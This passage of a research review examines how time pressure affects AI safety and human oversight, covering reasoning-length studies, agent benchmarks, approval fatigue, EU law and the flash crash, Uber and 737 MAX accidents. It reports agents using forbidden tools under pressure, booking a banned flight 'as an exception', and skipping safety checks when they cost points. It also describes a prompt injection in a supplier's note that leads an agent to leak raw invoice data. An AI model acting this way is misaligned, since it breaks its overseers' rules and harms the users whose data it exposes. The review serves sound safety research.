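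Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short, because an early prediction doesn't prove that the later reasoning has no effect. They generated eight reasoning traces per request, kept only the beginning of each, and sampled eight final answers from every shortened trace. They measured disagreement among those answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that are refusals. This is 0 when the answers all agree and 1 when they split evenly. With only the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, roughly what a 95-to-5 split would give. Stopping a model after 400 of its usual 2,000 tokens of reasoning would then seldom change whether it refuses.

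Turning reasoning off altogether left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where the outcome changed, GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more with reasoning on, as deliberative alignment would suggest. The other three models tended to comply more with reasoning on, for both harmful and harmless requests, so turning it off tended to reduce both harmful answers and help with legitimate questions.

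A model's written reasoning can look like deliberation when it isn't. Ri and colleagues looked for places where a reasoning trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and sampled 100 final answers from just before and just after each switch. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answers. When a switch did have an effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the direction its wording implied, so real deliberation does occur, but rarely.

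Prompting the models to think harder about safety mostly made them more cautious about everything, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, inserting safety reminders into Olmo's reasoning cut its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 33%, but raised its rate of refusing harmless ones from 21% to 45%.

### When the model has to work out the harm

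The results differ when no single passage states the harmful aim. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on requests whose purpose becomes clear only after the model combines information from different places. With texts of 64,000 tokens, 95% of responses were safe on average when the text stated the harmful request plainly, but only 42% were when the models had to infer the same aim.

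The experiment then varied how much reasoning two OpenAI models did before answering. The table shows the share of safe responses when the model had to infer the aim.

| Model and length of text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, no added text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

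More reasoning made both models safer, with diminishing returns. For GPT-OSS-20B, going from low to medium effort added about 1,600 characters of reasoning and raised safety by 53 percentage points. Going from medium to high added another 1,900 characters but raised safety by only 16 points.

Fu and colleagues also examined the smaller model's reasoning to see why it failed. At low effort, 73% of its responses put the information together without recognising that the result was harmful, compared with 13% at high effort. Another 20% of the low-effort responses warned about the harm but helped anyway, and high effort only halved that share. More time seems to help a model notice harm more than it helps the model act on what it has noticed.

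When Fu and colleagues hid harmless aims in the same way, GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed at least 95% of them correctly, so difficulty in understanding the text doesn't explain the failures.

### How both findings can be true

The most plausible explanation is that reasoning improves safety when it uncovers something the model needs to know to decide. A model can decide to refuse before it writes anything if the request is recognisably harmful on a first reading, but if the harm appears only after several steps of inference, the model has to take those steps before it can see a reason to refuse. Ri and colleagues point to a similar pattern in ordinary reasoning tasks, where other researchers could often read the final answer from the first tokens on easy questions but much less often on hard ones.

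An average over many requests can understate how much reasoning time matters on difficult ones. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are obviously harmful and a model always refuses them, while the other 10% resemble the 64,000-token texts. Cutting the reasoning from high effort to low would reduce safe responses on the difficult requests from 63% to 12%, but would reduce the overall share only from about 96% to 91%. An agent that works through long logs and documents may meet many more of these difficult requests.

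The choice of models also matters. Fu and colleagues varied reasoning effort only for GPT-OSS models, and GPT-OSS-20B was the only model that refused more with reasoning in the experiments of Ri and colleagues, so the two sets of results agree where they overlap. GPT-OSS's training may be part of the reason, since OpenAI developed both the models and deliberative alignment. These results don't show that extra reasoning would make a Qwen or Phi model safer.

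The effort experiment also counts only harmful responses, so a model that had become more likely to refuse any request would look safer. A more decisive test would take the requests whose aims must be inferred, add harmless requests of the same form, and measure at what point in the reasoning the outcome is settled.

### Telling a model about a deadline

A stated deadline can change behaviour even if the model has unlimited time to reason. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, gave agents a task and two tools that could complete it. One tool was safe. The instructions forbade the other and explained the harm it would do. The test ran like this:

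1. The agent tried to complete the task without any pressure.
2. The safe tool always returned an error, with a note that the agent was not at fault.
3. Twelve messages followed, each applying more pressure than the last.
4. The run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or had been through all twelve messages.

Time was one of six kinds of pressure. The time-pressure messages could shorten the deadline from more than six months to less than an hour. They also described larger losses from delay, more urgent orders and closer monitoring, and came from increasingly senior people. The table shows how often each agent used the forbidden tool.

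| Model | Before any pressure | With time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 20.1% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% |
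| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.4% |

Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool. The models answered no in more than 99% of cases on average, so ignorance of the rules was not the problem.

It is much less clear that the deadline caused the increase. The other five pressures, which included financial losses and threats to replace the agent, averaged between 42.8% and 49.0%, so time pressure had no special effect. The agents also had more chances to fail, because they had up to 12 turns before the first pressure message and up to 156 by the end of the run.

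A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates the effect of repetition alone. If each of the 13 rounds carried the same independent risk as the first, o3 would use the forbidden tool in about 25% of runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 39%. The actual rate for o3 is only half the estimate, so repetition could account for its whole increase. The actual rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash is twice the estimate, so the messages or the repeated errors must have made each round riskier.

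The timing of the failures also suggests that a close deadline was only part of the cause. On average across the models and all six pressures, 35% of failures came before any pressure message and another 23% came after the first, mildest one. A fairer test of deadlines would compare these runs with others in which the safe tool fails just as often but the messages are neutral.

### Urgent goals that conflict with rules

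*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) put agents under pressure by giving them goals they could hardly reach without breaking a rule. In one example, a traveller urgently needed to be in Tokyo by nine in the morning, but a strict rule forbade air travel. The agent searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight "as an exception". When the request was not worded urgently, the agent faced the same problem but apologised and explained that there was no permitted route.

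Across travel planning, web browsing, tool use and a medical scenario, all five models tested followed fewer of their rules under pressure. Llama-3-70B had the smallest drop, from 43% to 40%. GPT-4o followed 71% of its rules under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, but the share of tasks in which it reached its goal rose from 61% to 69%, so it was apparently giving up safety for results and not just becoming confused.

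Jiang and Tang tried three main remedies. One repeats the rules prominently in the instructions, and another makes the agent criticise its own plan before acting. The third, called pressure isolation, separates planning from execution so that the planner doesn't see the urgent messages or the repeated tool failures. The table shows the share of rules kept under high pressure.

| Model | No remedy | Repeated rules | Self-criticism | Pressure isolation |
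|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 51.1% | 52.9% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.8% | not reported | not reported | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8% | 40.9% | 33.4% | 35.4% |

Isolation clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but made little difference to GPT-4o. For Qwen3-32B, it shrank the gap between low and high pressure from 13 percentage points to about 5, but roughly two-thirds of the reduction came from the agent following fewer rules under low pressure. Repeating the rules worked better for this model.

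Self-criticism gave GPT-4o more opportunity to deliberate, but the model followed slightly fewer rules, which is evidence against a simple version of the deliberative alignment hypothesis. Jiang and Tang think that capable models use the extra reasoning to justify breaking a rule. They used GPT-4o, one of the models under test, to measure these justifications, so this measure is weaker evidence than the counts of broken rules. But their interpretation fits the earlier results. In this experiment, the model had already been given the rule, so more reasoning could reveal little harm that it didn't already know about.

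Pressure isolation would also be risky in a moving world. Hiding a false or exaggerated deadline from a planner does no harm, but a planner that doesn't know how soon a car will reach an obstacle may take too long. A designer could instead have a separate monitor track the time, as in a Simplex system, and switch to the fallback when the time budget runs out.

### When a safety check has a price

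Checking a plan takes time, so an agent that loses by being slow has a reason to skip the check. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies a related incentive with a game in which each agent has a hidden unsafe option that only another agent can discover. The agent that discovers it loses points and gives up the chance of a separate reward.

Models much newer than those in *PropensityBench* checked far less often when the game deducted more points for each check. GPT-5.6 Sol made the check in 99% of decisions when the deduction was 0.15 points and in 4% when it was 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 100% with no deduction to 13% at 0.40. Under the game's scoring, a team does better without checks once the deduction exceeds 0.30, so both models were broadly following the incentives they had been given. The game waited for every move, but a developer who penalises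 an agent for each second of delay may create the same incentive.

### Counting unfinished answers

A limit on reasoning can also distort the safety score. If the limit cuts a model off before it answers, the researcher has to decide how to score the missing answer. Counting it as unsafe makes short reasoning look dangerous even if the model would have chosen well.

Some of Malenfant's results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenThinker3-7B had an unsafe rate of 99.5%, but only about 4% of its output was in the required format. Some of its apparently unsafe choices may therefore have been answers that it never finished or wrote in the wrong format. Repeating the test with a higher output limit would show whether unfinished answers caused the high rate.

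However, malformed output doesn't always count as unsafe in this game, since Mistral NeMo produced valid output only 7% of the time but had an unsafe rate of 14%.

Fu and colleagues' scoring creates the opposite bias. They counted a response as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the harmful aim, so an answer cut off halfway would normally pass as safe. The same cut-off could therefore make a model look more dangerous in one study and safer in another. Researchers can avoid this by reporting unfinished answers separately.

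### Testing safety in a moving world

In all five studies, the environment waits for the model. They test short reasoning, stated deadlines or what the model gives up to make a check, but none measures what happens when the situation changes before the model has decided whether an action is allowed.

Some experiments on agents in environments that do not wait come closer to testing whether less time to think makes agents less safe. The road-crossing games and the hazard scenes of Zheng and colleagues test whether an agent avoids accidents in a moving world. They don't show whether an agent that would otherwise refuse a harmful order, or respect a rule that blocks its goal, still does so while the world is moving.

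Researchers could test that by combining the existing methods. They would run eight versions of each scenario, with long or short reasoning, with or without a stated deadline, and with the environment paused or running. They could measure rule-breaking by whether the model uses the forbidden tool in *PropensityBench*, provided that the safe tool sometimes works.

In the running versions, researchers would no longer have to give an unfinished answer an arbitrary score. The default action would take effect, and they could record the harm it did. For example, if the network's default is to keep a compromised server online, the attacker can continue while the model is still reasoning toward the right decision.

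## Experiments on human overseers with seconds to decide

Time pressure affects human overseers as well as AI models. Most measurements of how quickly people can step in come from partly automated cars, which signal the driver to take over when the automation reaches its limits. Now that users decide whether to approve AI agents' commands, purchases and messages, researchers are also measuring how often they approve harmful ones.

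### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Take-over time runs from the moment a hazard appears or the car signals the driver to take over until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The experiments reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The highest average came from drivers who saw a 60-second countdown.

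The table shows what lengthened the average time when researchers compared two conditions within the same experiment.

| Condition | Added time |
|---|---|
| The request is only visual, without sound or vibration* | 1.4 s |
| The driver has more time available | 1.35 s |
| The driver is holding a device, such as a phone | 1.3 s |
| The driver's eyes were closed* | 1.2 s |
| It is the driver's first takeover, not the second | 1.0 s |
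| The car makes no request | 0.6 s |
| There is other traffic* | 0.5 s |
| The driver is watching or reading something hands-free | 0.3 s |

*Based on five or fewer experiments.

Age had no consistent effect. Drivers with more time probably respond later because they use the time to check their mirrors or adjust their position.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and drivers may feel less need to hurry in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers.

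### Why the average is not enough

In the braking example, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second has 2.75 seconds before it must brake. An average take-over time of 2.72 seconds seems just short enough, but we can't tell from an average how many drivers would be late, and some people need much longer than most.

The averages and standard deviations below come from individual experiments listed in a review by Liang and colleagues. The last three columns are a calculation that isn't in the review. It assumes that the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses.

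| Drivers | Average (standard deviation) | Later than 2.75 s | 99% respond within | 99.9% respond within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a video, with a visual and vibrating request | 1.88 s (0.80) | 13% | 4.5 s | 6.1 s |
| Young, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s (0.97) | 36% | 5.6 s | 7.4 s |
| Young, no other task, heavy traffic | 3.52 s (1.17) | 73% | 7.1 s | 9.1 s |

The drivers watching a video were the fastest of the 28 groups, yet about one in eight would brake too late. If the brakes take another half second to work, that rises to about one in four. Even without that extra half second, a driver who brakes after three seconds hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, and one who waits four seconds hits it at full speed.

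The calculation probably overstates how many drivers would miss this deadline, since people respond faster when they have less time. An earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to respond when they had three seconds and 3.04 when they had seven. But the published averages leave out participants who never responded, and an experiment with a few dozen alert volunteers can't show how often a driver falls asleep.

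Zhang and colleagues warn that collision risk depends on unusually slow responses, and that their results can't establish how much time is safe. A safety argument has to start from the proportion of drivers who may be late. If a fleet of cars makes 10,000 takeover requests a day and drivers respond in time to 99.9% of them, they still fail to respond in time to about ten a day.

### A fast response can be wrong

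Many experiments count a driver as having taken over once the steering wheel has turned by two degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10%, even if the driver has swerved into an occupied lane. Zhang and colleagues report that several studies found fast but dangerous braking or steering when drivers had little time or a heavy mental workload.

Getting ready to act and understanding the situation take different amounts of time. According to Liang and colleagues, the time drivers need to get their hands back on the controls changes little across situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The time before their first deliberate input varies much more. A car that only checks for hands on the wheel could therefore hand over control to a driver who doesn't yet know what is in the next lane.

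One review cited by Zhang and colleagues found that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over, and another found ten seconds adequate. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse if the request to take over comes much too early, since drivers may mistake it for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. For safety, the prediction has to be accurate for slow drivers in particular.

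### Approving the actions of AI agents

Understanding what an AI agent is about to do can take much longer than understanding a road. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

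Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
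| The same information, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information reduced mistakes but took time to read. Reviewers decided faster when it was organised around consequences than when they used the log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, although with 20 people per interface that difference could be due to chance. Even with the consequence-based interface, they took about half a minute to decide and approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. In the earlier example of an attack that spreads every ten seconds, it would reach three more machines during a typical decision.

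People also tend to accept a system's output even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the third, a new interface helped participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, though 12 people are too few to rule out a modest improvement. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

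In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when 36 people worked with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faulty code when an automatic check failed, but when a defect passed the checks, they often missed it and remained confident.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other users beforehand, and some said they checked less when they were in a hurry. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners said the same. A deadline may therefore reduce checking even when there is enough time for it. But these are people's own accounts, and the three experiments varied the interface or the agent's work, not the time limit.

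### Approval fatigue

An overseer also needs vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare problems over a long period. This is difficult when nearly every request is harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives measurements for the company's coding agent. Users approve 97% of its requests for permission. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most requests are probably safe, so the company also ran an experiment:

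1. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring.
2. They worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or refused its requests.
3. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

Only 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason for the difference, but people who approve quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests.

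An automated check using an AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so adding a human review would have made little difference. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had no files of their own at risk. People protecting their own work may be more careful, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated check.

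Automated review doesn't always do better than people. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. The simulated agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action let through about 40% of these seven, and an automated reviewer let through about 46%. Software may find it harder to recognise that an action exceeds a user's wishes than to recognise a destructive command.

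According to Anthropic, users start a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent in a mode that skips approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these failures reinforce one another, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has three steps:

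1. As agents do more of the work, people practise their skills less and lose track of what is going on.
2. They then judge the agent's work by shortcuts, such as how fluent it sounds, and approve it too readily.
3. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, they train agents to produce work that satisfies inattentive reviewers.

The first step goes back to Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators out of practice for the rare moments when they have to intervene. As evidence of skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The colonoscopy study is more direct evidence, because lower connectivity during a task doesn't show that someone has lost a skill.

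The direct evidence on coding agents for the second step comes from two small studies. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes one in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task progressed. The other, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), draws on interviews with 17 developers, who mostly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb. The paper's sources on approval fatigue include Anthropic's description, an anonymous website and a study of boredom among people supervising several uncrewed vehicles. Anthropic's test with 1,053 people is stronger evidence than these, although it covers single sessions rather than months of work.

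Mitchell and colleagues call the third step a potential feedback loop but don't measure it. It is plausible, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. Their reply is good when the situation keeps changing, but weaker when the agent can wait.

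The proposed remedies differ in how much time they need. Asking reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation may prevent mistakes, but it takes up some of the time they have to decide. When no urgent decision is pending, employers can arrange breaks, rotate staff and schedule practice without AI. They can also plant known errors in the agent's work to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

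### What better design can achieve

An earlier warning helps most directly. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and messages between vehicles. If the vehicle in the braking example detected the obstacle at 150 metres instead of 60, its driver would have 8.75 seconds instead of 2.75. By the calculation above, that would be enough for 99.9% of the young drivers in light traffic but not in heavy traffic. The 8.75 seconds would also have to be enough for drivers who take longer because they know they have more time.

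Reducing the number of requests helps less reliably. Yan let some participants set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or require the agent to ask. This cut requests from 18 to about 11. However, about 60% of the actions that went beyond the user's wishes still went ahead, compared with 40% when people decided on every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the unwanted actions themselves. Firmer rules might work better, but many people seem reluctant to commit to them.

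Agents can also ask for approval of a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks its user to review a plan first and the finished code later. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of plans but 3% of individual requests. Users evidently engage more with plans, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

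An approved plan, like a rule approved in advance, covers only the situations people had in mind, and the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers often treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, recommends automated systems that watch an agent as it works, flag unusual behaviour, and either stop the agent or alert a person. It says agents need this monitoring most when mistakes are serious or irreversible, or when the agent can choose freely among many tools. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor can overwhelm people with alerts.

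Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. A person who spends 33 seconds on each false alarm will spend 55 minutes a day on them, and will have little reason to expect the next alert to be real. Alerting a person also reintroduces the delay of waiting for a human response. Stopping the agent automatically avoids that delay, but helps only if stopping is safe.

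### The stop function in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that serve as safety components in road traffic management or electricity supply. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can intervene, or halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to monitor the system, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

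A provider may need something like a fallback controller to meet the safe-state requirement. But the article specifies no response time, so a system could have a working stop button that nobody can press soon enough. A regulator could still object that such a system fails the article's general requirement for effective human oversight.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need to comply. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the duties were due to begin, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include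 traffic management and electricity supply. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety rules, and Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

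## What accidents and stoppages in deployed systems show

Accident investigators can often reconstruct, to a fraction of a second, what an automated system and its overseers did before something went wrong. Their reports show whether the designers' assumptions about time were correct in practice. The best-documented cases involve a futures exchange, an airliner and self-driving cars. None of these systems was a language model, but each relied on an assumption about how much time there would be to think, who would do the thinking or what would happen in the meantime.

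### A five-second halt in the flash crash

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within minutes. Much of the early selling was in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on an exchange run by CME Group. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the official findings, one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. New York time, while buyers became scarce. In their conclusions, reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the regulators warned that a program that sells a large amount without regard to price can set off extreme movements.

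Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, gave the US Senate CME's account of the worst seconds:

1. At 2:45:27, the contract was trading just under 1,070 points. Several traders sold, and the price fell to 1,062.
2. This triggered a stop order, which is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Its 150 contracts pushed the price to 1,060.25, which triggered more stop orders and took the price to 1,059.
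3. Another stop order for 150 contracts pushed the price to 1,056, low enough to trigger still more.
4. At 2:45:28, after this six-point fall, CME's software stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds.
5. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1,097.

During the halt, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, except orders to trade at any price. Buy orders could therefore accumulate while the chain of automatic sales was suspended. Just before the halt, the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, so anyone who needed two seconds to decide whether to buy was relying on an outdated price.

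Duffy, CME's executive chairman, had an interest in showing that its safeguards worked, but the official timeline in FOW gives the same sequence. After the halt, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew. The E-mini recovered first, followed by a fund that tracks the same index. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on the largest seller stopping. Still, a single halt and recovery can't prove that the price would have kept falling without the halt.

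Individual shares offer a comparison with the E-mini because they traded on many exchanges that had no common halt. The comparison is rough, since a single company's shares usually have fewer buyers than the E-mini even on a calm day. At 2:46:10, the New York Stock Exchange switched trading in the consulting firm Accenture to a slower mode. Duffy believes that orders then moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. At 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover, Accenture shares traded at one cent. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that when other traders withdraw, the only offers left may be stub quotes, which are placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade.

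### What made a pause possible

CME could pause the E-mini market because trades happened only through its software, whereas a car has no such control over the street around it. For five seconds the software stopped matching orders, so no trades could move the price, and a real-time environment became nearly synchronous. This default action was also nearly harmless, because everyone kept the contracts they already had, although a trader who urgently needed to sell had to wait.

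A pause has to cover every place where the same activity could continue. In June 2010, US regulators approved a rule that required all US exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). CME Group's documentation, *Velocity Logic*, describes a similar safeguard that also pauses related contracts. When trading in a future stops, matching in the associated options stops too. It resumes a few seconds after the future does, so options traders can use the new futures price instead of a stale one.

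The right length for a trading pause depends on whether programs or people need the time to respond. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators found that five seconds had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after a major news event. On 6 May, trading programs could respond to the new prices within seconds. After a surprise announcement, people have to read the news and work out what it means, and the events behind it continue during the pause.

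A company could create a similar pause for an AI agent working in its database by locking the whole database. If the company blocked only the agent, other programs would keep changing the records, and the agent's information would become outdated while people discussed what to do.

### The one-second wait in Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table uses the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

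| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | The label changes repeatedly between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The software plans to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Steering around her is no longer possible; the software recognises an emergency and starts a one-second wait |
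| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The wait ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber called the one-second wait "action suppression". The software did not brake during that second, unless the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber had added the wait because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the software gave no alert when the wait began. It alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, while the fastest average take-over time in the experiments on drivers was 0.69 seconds.

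The wait contributed to the car's failure to stop, but it was not the main reason. The following estimates aren't in the NTSB's report, but they use its recorded speeds and the police finding that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road.

- When the radar first detected the pedestrian, the car was about 108 metres away and needed about 22 metres to stop. Leaving aside any delay in the brakes, its deliberation budget was about 4.4 seconds.
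- When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 21 metres to stop. Immediate full braking would only just have prevented the collision. With a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39.
- Uber's software also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, even without the one-second wait.

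Removing the wait would therefore have helped little unless Uber had also relaxed its braking limits. Most of the available time had passed before the wait began. Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, and without that record it often predicted that she would stay where she was. So four seconds of observation produced no usable prediction that she would walk into the car's path. An interruptible algorithm would at least have kept its best estimate so far, for example that something was crossing the road.

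The software also could not respond to uncertainty by slowing down. Braking gently while it identified the object would have given it more time.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The software depended on her to intervene, but she was relying on it and looked down towards her phone from six seconds before impact until about one second before. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against this kind of inattention.

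The car came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched these off when its own software was driving and didn't fully replace them, so the car lost something close to a fallback controller. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available again, changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed, and let the car brake up to the permitted limit even when a collision was unavoidable.

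### Boeing's assumption of an immediate response

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which tilted the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS shortly after take-off on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Pilots could reverse each MCAS command with switches on the control wheel, but if the faulty reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it altogether, they had to use two other switches to turn off the motor that adjusts the tail. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would readily recognise the problem, take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls,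 and follow the procedure they had memorised. The guidance did not define "immediate" in seconds.

Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the same faulty reading also made the captain's control column vibrate to warn of a possible stall, and caused alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first. A response time measured with one warning is weak evidence of the time needed when several arrive together.

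The flight recorders show that moving the controls quickly was not enough:

- On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain partly reversed the movement. Five seconds after he finished, MCAS acted again, and he reversed this too. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder shows signs that the motor was on again. MCAS acted once more, and the nose dropped.
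- On the Lion Air flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times in the last six minutes, or about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered it each time until the last few, when they didn't fully reverse the movement.

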